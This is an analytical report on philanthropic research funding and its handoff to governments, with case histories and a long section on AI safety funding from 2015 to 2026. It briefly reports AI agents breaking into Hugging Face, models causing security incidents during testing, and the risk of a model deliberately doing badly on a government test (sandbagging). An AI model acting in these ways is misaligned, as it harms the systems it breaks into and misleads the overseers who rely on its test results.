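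The imaging bill failed twice and the joint bill passed, so the engineers may have made the difference. But the joint bill also had the Senate majority leader as a sponsor and about 170 sponsors in the House, up from about 70 in the previous Congress. Without Whitaker, Congress would probably still have created an imaging institute eventually, but it might not have included engineering. Hendee, Chien and Maynard, who wrote the history, had all campaigned for the institute, and Shu Chien directed a university institute named after Whitaker. Even so, Chien (2004), in *The National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering*, credits the foundation with a "pivotal role" in building the discipline but does not claim that it got the law passed.

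The new institute also brought less new money than its budget suggests. The NIH was already spending about $447 million a year on imaging research in fiscal 1999 (Diagnostic Imaging's *Imaging institute takes first steps toward uncertain future*), several times Whitaker's budget at its height. AIMBE had asked for an institute funded entirely with new appropriations, but $67 million of the institute's $111.7 million budget for 2002 came with grants that other parts of the NIH had handed over. They then transferred another $150 million, and the budget for 2003 was $278.2 million. On those figures, only about $60 million of the 2003 budget was new, roughly what Whitaker had been giving away each year. Growth had almost stopped by fiscal 2006, for which the administration requested $299.8 million, a rise of 0.5% (AIP's *FY06 Request* (2005)).

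A change in the NIH's rules may have mattered as much as the institute. The NIH's application form had asked researchers to state a hypothesis to test, which suited biologists but put engineers at a disadvantage, since engineers often want to build something and see whether it works. Around 2000 the NIH revised the instructions so that applicants could also propose to "create a novel design, solve a specific problem, or develop new technology".

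Whitaker's closure still left a gap, researchers told the Washington Examiner (*Scientists lose funding opportunities with closing of Whitaker Foundation*). In its best years the foundation could fund virtually every proposal its reviewers rated highly, which the NIH could not. Some researchers also worried that it had trained more biomedical engineers than the field could employ.

Chien told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that biomedical engineering would have taken 20 years longer to develop without Whitaker, a figure nobody can check. The number of American departments more than tripled after 1991, and some of the new ones were at universities without Whitaker grants. The foundation's president, Peter Katona, took the departments opened without grants as a sign of its wider influence, but they could equally mean that the field was already growing on its own.

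### Rice biotechnology

In 1981 the Rockefeller Foundation asked outside reviewers to look at its work on agriculture. They advised it to return to laboratory research. Weaver had planned the foundation's departure from biology 30 years earlier. The trustees approved a rice programme in 1984 and expected it to last 10 to 15 years. It ended in 2000 and cost roughly $100 million.

The foundation first had to interest good laboratories in rice, which hardly any of them studied. It made large grants to Cornell, Stanford and Purdue in the United States, Ghent in Belgium and Leiden in the Netherlands, and persuaded some reluctant scientists to take part. By 1988 the researchers had a map of rice DNA, and by 1990 they had put a new gene into a rice plant. The map showed where short, recognisable stretches of DNA lie. If one of them is next to a gene for disease resistance, a breeder can test a seedling's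 DNA for that stretch, whereas IRRI's breeders in the 1960s had to sow thousands of plants in an infested nursery and see which ones survived.

After that early success, the foundation concentrated on getting the methods to rice-eating countries. It paid for doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships, posted its own staff in Asia, held international meetings and published a journal, *Rice Biotechnology Quarterly*. The scientists it trained kept working together after they went home. The foundation also got to know the national agencies that might later pay for the work.

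China, India, Thailand and the Philippines continued the rice biotechnology research with national programmes. IRRI also sponsored an Asian Rice Biotechnology Network, which carried on the joint research. Four is a small share of the 30 or so countries that took part, but some of the others were rich countries whose laboratories had done the early work, and smaller rice growers could use the network. The network was less secure than the national programmes because it depended on IRRI, and so on the international donors whose money had begun to run short in the 1990s.

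The successor funders had strong reasons to pay. Rice was the staple food for much of their population, and China and India already had large public systems of agricultural research. They would probably have taken up rice genetics eventually, as Japan did when it began sequencing the rice genome in the 1990s. The foundation made the science possible some years earlier and trained people to do it in poorer countries.

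The Rockefeller Archive Center overstates one of the results when it says that golden rice, a genetically modified rice that supplies vitamin A, offered better nutrition to millions. Farmers could not legally grow it anywhere until the Philippines approved it in 2021, and a Philippine court withdrew that approval in 2024. The scientists who created golden rice had finished their part of the work by 2000. Years of technical problems, regulation and public opposition followed, which a programme of research and fellowships could do little about.

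### Nanotechnology and cryonics

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about machines the size of molecules. These "assemblers" would bond atoms precisely enough to "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", including copies of themselves. He also warned that badly designed assemblers might copy themselves without limit and consume the living world. He and his supporters founded the Foresight Institute to promote the idea, and private gifts provided most of its funding. His detailed technical book, *Nanosystems*, did not appear until 1992, the year he testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore.

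Chemists and physicists were meanwhile working at the same scale for other reasons. They had microscopes that could move single atoms, and in 1985 Richard Smalley and his colleagues had discovered a form of carbon with 60 atoms arranged like a football, for which he shared a Nobel Prize. In the late 1990s officials led by Mihail Roco, an engineer at the NSF, planned a national programme around such work. President Clinton announced it in January 2000 as the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Federal spending rose from about $270 million that year to about $1 billion in 2004. (Muehlhauser dates the initiative to 2003, but that was when President Bush signed a law making it permanent.) The money went to chemistry, new materials and electronics. Very little went to assemblers, and the initiative largely excluded Drexler.

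Smalley had made the scientific case against assemblers in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that a chemical reaction involves a dozen or so atoms in a tiny space, and that a machine controlling each of them would need more fingers than could fit. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so the atoms they moved would tend to stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position and let them react by ordinary chemistry, much as living cells do when they build proteins.

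The two men continued the argument in letters that the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* published on 1 December 2003, two days before Bush signed the law. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but enzymes need water, and he doubted that they could make steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that his proposal did not depend on enzymes, and that machines could do the positioning without water. Smalley said that Drexler still had not explained what chemistry would make this work.

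They also accused each other of bad motives. Drexler thought scientists denied that assemblers were possible for fear that frightening stories about them might endanger the new funding. Smalley accused Drexler of scaring children with a danger that did not exist.

Congress tried to stay out of the dispute. The House version of the law called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but the final version called for a study of molecular self-assembly instead. In self-assembly, which chemists already studied, molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them. The National Research Council looked at Drexler's proposals anyway. It reported in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict how well the machines he proposed would work, and it advised the government to support researchers who could produce laboratory demonstrations.

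Muehlhauser thinks the advocates may have made their position worse. They sought publicity before they had done much technical work, and they dismissed the established scientists who might otherwise have joined them. Many chemists resented an unproven idea getting more attention than their research, and some wrongly believed it was also getting a lot of money. The chemists responded by keeping the advocates out. But Muehlhauser stresses that he is unsure how much any of this mattered. If assemblers can't work, or can't work with any foreseeable technology, a more tactful campaign would have had the same result.

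The advocates' contribution to the federal programme that passed them over is also hard to judge. Drexler made "nanotechnology" a familiar word and gave politicians a reason to be curious about it, but the microscopes and the new forms of carbon would have attracted public money under some other name. The case doesn't meet the definition of a handoff, because private donors remained the main supporters of molecular manufacturing. In the earlier soil fungi case, the government at least hired the foundation's researchers to work on something else, but here it mostly paid other people.

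Cryonics, the freezing of people who have just died in the hope that future doctors can revive them, never got even that far. The practice began in the 1960s, and 50 years later cryonics companies had preserved only about 250 people. No government has taken it up, mainly because nobody has shown that revival is possible, and health agencies with limited money have little reason to pay for a treatment that may never work. Advocates also made enemies of cryobiologists, who study how cold affects living tissue, much as Drexler's supporters made enemies of chemists. According to Mike Darwin, who is a cryonicist and so not a neutral source, cryobiologists called the advocates frauds until the advocates threatened to sue, changed the rules of their professional societies to keep them out, and urged California's funeral regulators to shut them down. He says cryobiologists also threatened to boycott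 the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own.

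## Who has paid for AI safety research, 2015 to 2026

The first sizeable grants for AI safety research came in 2015, sixty years after the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 towards the Dartmouth workshop. Until then, the few people working on the subject had relied mostly on small gifts from individuals. Governments began funding the field in 2023. By 2026, both philanthropies and governments were giving far more, but philanthropic funding had grown faster. AI companies were probably spending as much on safety as either.

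### The first grants, 2015 to 2019

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a small charity concerned with catastrophic risks. The institute received about 300 proposals and that summer shared about $7 million among 37 projects, most of them at universities. The Open Philanthropy Project, which gave away money for the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, added about $1.2 million to the round.

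Moskovitz and Tuna's grant-maker soon became the field's main funder. It announced its present name, Coefficient Giving, in November 2025, by which time it had directed more than $4 billion to all its causes (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger claims that it "jumpstarted" the field from 2015. That seems fair for later years, though most of the money in the first round was Musk's.

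Some of Open Philanthropy's early grants went to universities. In 2016 it gave about $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It began funding doctoral fellowships in 2018, and in 2019 it gave $55 million over five years for a policy research centre at Georgetown University. One of the largest early safety grants was its $30 million over three years, starting in 2017, to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Open Philanthropy also got a seat on OpenAI's board. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company to raise money from investors, and it became a leading commercial developer.

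Berger recalls that the field lacked people and a clear strategy more than it lacked money, so much of the early funding paid for training. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a side project by students linked to a Stanford group, who wanted to prepare software engineers for safety careers over a summer. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The programme, now called ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and accepts 4% to 7% of applicants. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Berger cites this figure and discloses that his wife works there. Applicants this committed might well have entered the field without MATS, so the percentage is weak evidence of how many people the programme added.

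### A collapse and a recovery

A second large donor, the FTX Future Fund, appeared in February 2022. It drew on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and committed more than $130 million to AI safety and other causes within about four months. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned, and some grantees never received what the fund had promised them.

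Coefficient was by then once again by far the largest funder, and it was slow to expand. The table shows its commitments in the years for which it has published comparable figures. The broader total adds security and "fieldbuilding", which mainly means training and recruitment.

| Year | Technical AI safety only | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46 million | $168 million |
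| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | – | Over $1 billion (forecast) |

Berger describes 2024 as a slow start for the technical team. Early in 2025 the team concluded that better AI models had made safety experiments easier, and that the field now had useful things to study but too little money and too few people. It published a detailed request for proposals and made more than 200 technical grants that year, averaging under $800,000.

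In March 2026 Berger still warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because his staff might spend their time helping to start organisations that could use more money later. Giving did rise dramatically, and Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

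A few very large grants account for much of the increase. Resolution, a new alignment organisation, received $160 million. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory that had received $36 million in November 2025, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is to get $68 million over three years. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the study of early field growth, was one of two people who recommended the Epoch grant. If all three grants count towards 2026, they make up nearly 30% of the expected total.

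Coefficient has also relaxed its approval process. A typical grant now needs the active agreement of only one person besides the grant's main investigator. A $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute took 12 days from the first conversation to approval. Coefficient says it is hurrying because it thinks very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and because it expects a great deal of new philanthropic money, which organisations will spend better if they have already had time to hire. Quick decisions could let more weak proposals through, but these grants are too recent to tell whether they have.

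Other donors give less. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provides most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, supports AI safety through Schmidt Sciences. Both helped fund FAR.AI, a research institute that raised more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Coefficient was also a principal supporter, so even with several funders, the institute partly depends on the largest one.

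### How public money arrived

Public agencies were already funding neighbouring subjects, such as the security and reliability of machine learning, before 2023. The first American government programme with safety as its stated aim was probably Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which NSF announced in 2023. It offered $20 million over fiscal 2023 and 2024, part of it paid by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The first awards, worth $10.9 million, went to university researchers in the autumn of 2023. The whole programme, at $10 million a year, was equal to about 0.1% of NSF's budget. NSF had planned only these two rounds, and the later cuts to federal research grants must have made a third less likely.

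Britain spent more, committing an initial £100 million in 2023 to a government taskforce on advanced AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Unlike NSF, the institute employs its own researchers, whose main job is to test the most powerful models, often before companies release them.

The institute also gives grants to outside researchers. Its Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with over £15 million, and early in 2026 it announced another £12 million and its first 60 grants. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists 15 partners. At least ten are companies, foundations or private funds, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. The others include research agencies and safety institutes in Britain, Canada and Australia. OpenAI's £5.6 million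 is the only contribution with a published figure. It is 21% of the £27 million total and nearly half of the later £12 million, so the private share must be more than a fifth and could be well over half.

The project's first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute's staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a board made the decisions. About one applicant in 13 succeeded. Most of the recipients the institute describes are university professors from other fields, such as economics and physics, so the money seems to be drawing new people into AI safety. The institute planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026.

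In October 2026, shortly before the annual budget, the government promised another £120 million ($161 million) for the institute itself, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This is more than the initial £100 million, though the institute will presumably spend it over several years. Ministers were reacting partly to security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic models had caused during testing, and to events on 22 October, when governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

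The same budget package included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will each add £100 million in credits for using their models. At face value, the companies are giving twice as much as the government, but the credits cost them less than that to provide. The lab will mainly use AI to detect biological threats and speed up vaccines, so very little of this funding is for making AI itself safe.

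The American equivalent is much smaller. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute within its standards agency in 2023, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million for fiscal 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It works on standards and tests models under agreements with AI companies, but it doesn't fund a research field through grants. I know of no private money in its budget.

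Two other public programmes are of similar size or somewhat larger. In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its safety institute. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research, set aside £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI.

Berger, the CEO of Coefficient Giving, said that these public institutes in America, Britain and elsewhere had also struggled to keep staff (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). His organisation competes with them for staff to some extent, but his claim is plausible, since a safety researcher at a large AI company can earn millions of dollars a year.

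### The Genesis Mission

The largest new American AI programme, the Trump administration's $5 billion Genesis Mission, pays researchers to use AI in other sciences. Riddle (2026) reported for NPR, in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*, that it had funded nearly 300 projects in fields from biotechnology to nuclear energy, and mentioned no safety research among them. A few of the projects might count as safety research under a generous definition, but nothing suggests that safety has its own budget.

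Such a programme can redirect researchers. Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale and one of the grantees, learned in January 2026 that the government would not renew an existing grant because its programme was ending. His laboratory already used AI to design genomes, so he wrote a successful proposal for the Genesis Mission on that part of his work. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, compared the Genesis Mission to the postwar expansion of public research that Vannevar Bush planned. The historian Patrick McCray told Riddle that President Roosevelt, whom Bush advised, had spoken of a war against disease, while the new plan was mainly about economic competition.

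### Resolution

Berger told Smith that philanthropy could train experts whom regulators might later hire. The best-known recent move was in the opposite direction, when Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK institute, became the leader of a Coefficient-funded nonprofit in 2026.

Resolution, first called Sequent, dates from June 2026. According to Pirate Wires' *resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026), it announced its grant from Coefficient Giving in the week of 10 July, and the sum was about four times what Musk had given OpenAI as a nonprofit. Of the $160 million, $108 million is guaranteed and up to $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and its need for computing power, according to its *announcing our usd160m grant from coefficient giving*. It can pass on a small part of the guaranteed money to other researchers. The process took six weeks from the first conversation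 to a confirmed grant.

The table sets the grant beside the public programmes, with pounds converted at the October 2026 rate.

| Programme | Total | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | One new organisation |
| Extra money for the UK institute, October 2026 | $161 million | The institute |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | $79 million | Several research teams |
| Alignment Project | $36 million | 60 projects so far |
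| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million | University researchers, over two years |

One grant from one donor was more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, which 15 partners had built up on behalf of a government institute. Without its conditional part, the grant would still be three times as large. The British government's extra £120 million came three months later and was almost exactly equal to the whole grant, probably by coincidence.

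Resolution intends to spend the money on a large team and a lot of computing. It says its pay will be well above what universities and nonprofits offer, though below what the leading AI companies give their staff in shares. A government institute would struggle to match that, because other civil servants would expect the same. Still, Irving's move is only one case, and the institute's budget has grown since he left. Resolution is also more vulnerable than the institute to a donor's change of mind, since Coefficient is its only funder at first. It hopes to attract others once it has results.

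### What the companies spend

No leading AI company publishes a figure for its spending on safety research. The sums these companies give to outsiders are easier to find, and they are small. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and some philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' joint body on safety, reported one round of more than $5 million for 11 recipients in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. At the end of 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for alignment research, with help from Eric Schmidt.

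OpenAI made the clearest promise about internal spending. In July 2023 it said it would give a new alignment team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The team broke up in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had struggled to get enough computing power.

*Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company keeps its safety research inside the business because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. That overlap also makes the spending hard to measure. An engineer who stops a model from deleting a customer's files is both working on safety and improving the product, so an accountant could put her salary under either heading.

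A small fraction of these companies' revenue would exceed most grants. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). One per cent of that is $163 million, slightly more than the Resolution grant.

### Donors who own AI shares

Most of the new money that Coefficient is preparing for would come from people who work at AI companies. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and the shares rose 17% on the first day. Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at that price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion, into a new Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approve, and matches its employees' pledges of shares.

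Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that the fund, staff pledges and matching could yield $156 billion for charity. This apparently leaves out the founders, since their pledge and the fund alone come to about $187 billion. If donors spent a tenth of the $156 billion each year, it would add about 2.5% to the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025. Inquisitr gets about a quarter because it compares the whole pool, which donors would spend over many years, with a single year's giving.

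The most widely quoted forecast is from Nan Ransohoff of the payments firm Stripe, who estimated in May 2026 that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that if donors spent 10% of this each year, it would come to around $40 billion, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

Nobody knows how much of this would go to AI safety. Many of these donors care about global poverty or animal welfare. The Public Benefit Fund might make large donations to existing nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people, and its main example is helping workers who lose out because of AI. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a company, so it won't be an independent foundation. If 3% of $37 billion a year went to AI safety, that would be about $1.1 billion, roughly what Coefficient expects to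 commit in 2026.

Very little money had arrived by the end of November 2026. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

The value of these pledges rises and falls with the share price, and the matching makes the effect larger. Suppose a longer-serving Anthropic employee, who qualifies for the 3-to-1 match, pledges shares worth $1 million. The company adds $3 million in shares, and a charity can plan on $4 million. If the price falls by 80% before anyone sells, $800,000 is left. The Public Benefit Fund also depends on Anthropic's value, because the board can add 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in that value above a set baseline.

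Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely such a fall is within two years. One person he consulted had the instinct that the probability was "not that low" and, if anything, higher than the 10% estimated by Claude, Anthropic's model. Chen also suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn already hold a lot of wealth in AI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested in that round, though most of his fortune came from Facebook.

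How much a crash would matter depends on its cause. Another of Chen's commenters suggested that it might not matter much, because money for safety would be worth less in a world where it happened. That holds if the shares fall because AI progress has stalled, since there would be more time to solve the problem. But if they fall because interest rates rise, a competitor takes the customers or, as Chen imagines, a government closes one company in favour of another, powerful AI would be as close as before and the safety researchers would have lost their funding. The FTX collapse had nothing to do with progress in AI, and its grantees still lost their money.

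Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the valuations of the companies under scrutiny. Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse what happened when its agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. That case doesn't quite show the dependence Stan describes, because Coefficient, which funds Redwood, has got its money mostly from a Facebook fortune. Facebook's parent company, Meta, also develops AI, but it was not under investigation. Stan's argument is stronger for the next few years, when an institute that criticises Anthropic may be asking Anthropic's employees for funding. Berger says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but Smith reports that Anthropic's executives favour it, and names it and the OpenAI Foundation as the two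 likely main channels for the new money.

### The money in 2026

Any total for 2026 combines a few published figures with a lot of guesswork. The estimate for the UK institute assumes that its first £100 million lasted two years, or about $67 million a year, and that its budget has grown since. The estimate for the companies assumes that the main developers together employ about 500 safety staff, each costing $1 million to $2 million a year, including computing power. That number of staff is a guess, and the true sum could easily be half or twice as much.

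| Source | 2026 | Measured or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, commitments | Over $1 billion | Its own forecast, late in the year |
| Other philanthropists | $50–150 million | Estimated |
| UK AI Security Institute, own work | $70–100 million | Estimated |
| Other public programmes, including the public part of the Alignment Project | $30–80 million | Estimated |
| Genesis Mission, for safety | None known | Not measured |
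| Company grants to outsiders | At least $7.5 million (OpenAI, to the Alignment Project) | Measured |
| Company research on safety | $500 million to $1 billion | Estimated, very rough |

The first row exaggerates philanthropy's lead because it counts commitments, so a three-year grant appears in full in its first year. If Coefficient's grants last three years on average and its grantees spend them evenly, they would spend about $500 million of its money in 2026. That is still 2.5 to 5 times the estimate for all public programmes combined. On the same basis, the companies' own spending would equal or exceed Coefficient's.

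## What the successful transitions shared, and whether AI safety research fits

By the end of 2026 several governments were paying for AI safety research, but philanthropists were probably spending at least two and a half times as much. Government had therefore not taken over the field. Six conditions recur in the histories of the earlier fields and might make a handoff more likely:

- A government agency had a job to do that required the research.
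- The field had produced results that people outside it could see.
- Trained people already existed, along with institutions to employ them.
- The foundation had a way of paying for research that a government could copy.
- The foundation and the government both paid for several years.
- More than one public body wanted the work.

The table scores ten fields against these conditions. The scores are judgements, and another reader of the same histories could reasonably disagree with several of them.

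| Field | Outcome | Agency needed it | Visible results | People and institutions | Method to copy | Overlap | Several public funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | Handoff | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| University aeronautics | Handoff | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Little | Yes |
| Crop research in Mexico | Handoff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| International crop research | Handoff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
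| Rice biotechnology | Handoff in four countries | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Biomedical engineering | Handoff | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Bioethics | Mixed funding | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Early AI | Public money, insecure | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Still private | No | No | No | No | No | No |
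| Cryonics | Still private | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Three conditions separate the eight fields that got public money from the two that didn't: an agency that needed the work, visible results, and trained people with somewhere to work. They tend to come together, and all three could depend on whether the technology works. If it doesn't, it has no results to show, few people make careers in it, and no agency wants it. Results may matter most. The American government was willing to spend billions on science at the scale of molecules, and it gave the money to chemists who already had results to show.

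Early AI, like the successful fields, had an agency that wanted it, but it lacked the last three conditions. The Rockefeller Foundation made one small grant, so ARPA had no funding method to copy and the two never funded the field together for long. ARPA then became almost the only funder. But none of these three conditions can be essential. Aeronautics succeeded even though the Guggenheim Fund paid for buildings, the Army later paid through contracts, and their funding hardly overlapped. Mexico's crop research lasted with a single public funder. The Mexican ministry may have been steadier than ARPA because farmers would have noticed if the research had stopped, while few people outside the field noticed when ARPA lost interest in robots.

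Patient donors and publicity were as common in the failures as in the successes, so neither was enough to bring about a transition. Donors kept cryonics and molecular nanotechnology going for decades, and Eric Drexler wrote a popular book on nanotechnology and had a hearing in the Senate.

Ten fields are too few to prove much. If the six conditions had nothing to do with the outcome, and each was missing from two of the ten fields at random, any one condition would have a 1 in 45 chance of being missing from exactly the two failures. There would be about a 1 in 8 chance that at least one of the six fit this pattern. The real chance of a misleading match is probably higher, because anyone who scores the fields already knows how each one turned out. The table also leaves out most of the forgotten fields.

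A field can also do well without a government agency taking it over, as law and economics did with backing from conservative foundations. According to Muehlhauser, 16 of the 33 economists whom the Olin Foundation paid to take law degrees found academic posts, mostly in law schools. The universities then paid their salaries.

### How AI safety research scores

Britain's AI Security Institute exists to find out what advanced models can do and how to make them safer, so a public body there needs the research. Its American counterpart is much weaker. Now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), it has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that its officials were recently asked to report informally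 to a White House office, although the centre is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a news site's rewrite of the same agency story, reports that one director lasted only days and the next a few months, and puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year.

Congress may give an American agency a firmer reason to care about AI safety. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). A bill that Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in November goes further by requiring developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release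 (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

An agency with that job would need good tests for those dangers. It would have less use for research on the central question of alignment, whether a model's aims match its developers' intentions. AI safety therefore risks the same outcome as the soil fungi research, where the ministry wanted the researchers but not their original question. Testing and alignment do overlap, because a model that deliberately did badly on a test would fool the agency, and alignment researchers study how to detect that.

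The results of AI safety research are harder to show outsiders than those of aviation or crop research. Jimmy Doolittle could land an aeroplane without seeing the ground, and a minister could walk through a field of short wheat. When safety research succeeds, an accident doesn't happen. The public has mostly seen the problem rather than the solution. Bioethics is the closest parallel, since a scandal created much of the demand for its advice.

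Measuring progress is also difficult. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, noted in Head Topics that earlier tests of AI agents checked only the final outcome, such as whether the agent had booked a flight, and missed errors along the way. The government has no standard process for testing how safely agents behave. ARPA's speech programme had a similar problem when its managers could not agree on whether it had met its target.

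The supply of people looks better. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, the training programme that Coefficient Giving funds, rose about twentyfold in three years. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told the magazine that safety had become very popular in computer science and that universities were "not hurting for students". But there may be too few people to supervise them. Boyd Kane, in *AI Safety has a scaling problem*, argues that fellowships reject over 95% of qualified applicants because there aren't enough mentors. That figure is probably too high, because MATS rejects 93% to 96% of all its applicants, and the rate for qualified ones could be that high only if almost all applicants were qualified.

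Warren Weaver spent most of his money outside biophysics because young physicists saw no permanent jobs there. Many safety researchers work for AI companies or for nonprofits that depend on one donor. Neither employer is as secure as the biochemistry departments Weaver could rely on, though computer science departments could fill that role for AI safety.

Governments have already copied some of the donors' methods. Britain's Alignment Project makes project grants much as a foundation would. But the British institute also does a lot of research with its own staff, and Kohler suggests a reason officials might prefer this. The American government once favoured its own bureaux because it could control them more closely and continuously. A government institute can take over part of a field this way, but it leaves out university researchers. Governments would find it much harder to copy a 12-day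 approval or a $160 million grant to one new organisation that pays far more than a university does.

Philanthropies and governments have shared the cost of some AI safety programmes since 2023, including NSF's first grants for safe AI, so the field meets the condition of overlapping funders for now.

AI safety also has several public funders, but most of their money comes from Britain. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a hand-compiled 2026 catalogue of the field's events and grants, lists about $309 million from five public funders. The British institute and ARIA provided 75% of it, about the same as ARPA's share of federal AI spending in 1984. If a future British government lost interest, the publicly funded part of the field would shrink about as suddenly as robotics did in the 1970s.

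AI safety therefore meets more of the conditions than early AI did, but its position is weaker than molecular biology's was in 1945. It has the overlap and a method that governments can copy. In one country, a government agency clearly needs the research, but that need is doubtful in the richest country.

### Where AI differs from the earlier fields

**Companies hold the models and the computing power.** The Rockefeller Foundation could buy an ultracentrifuge for a university, and the university then had an instrument as good as anyone's. A grant can't do the same for AI. Training a leading model in 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars and used more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Transformer. Resolution's whole grant would not cover that cost.

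But most safety researchers need only to study such a model, not train one, and they can often use models that companies rent out or release for download. Similarly, the Guggenheim schools of aeronautics did well with wind tunnels in 1930, without building airliners. The analogy is weaker for research on unreleased models and on how companies train them. OpenAI invited outside groups to study its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and they could have done much less otherwise. The NSA bill would give one government agency a right of access, but it wouldn't help professors.

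AI companies could also end up as the main funder. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but it counts a rise in papers on the subject from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. Some of the money must have come through general grants to laboratories, but companies and universities evidently paid for much of the rest. Company funding also kept speech recognition research going when ARPA stopped supporting it. But while a company has good reasons to pay for research that makes its product more reliable, it has much weaker reasons to pay for research that might show it should delay the product. Government or philanthropic money would still matter most for the second kind.

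**Governments promote the industry they would be studying.** The Trump administration's framework for testing new models, set out in a June 2026 executive order, is voluntary. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that in July the government put $5 billion into using AI for science, while the administration's science adviser told Congress that federal research funding as a whole would fall in 2027. A government that wants its AI companies to beat China's may not want its own researchers to publish reasons for caution.

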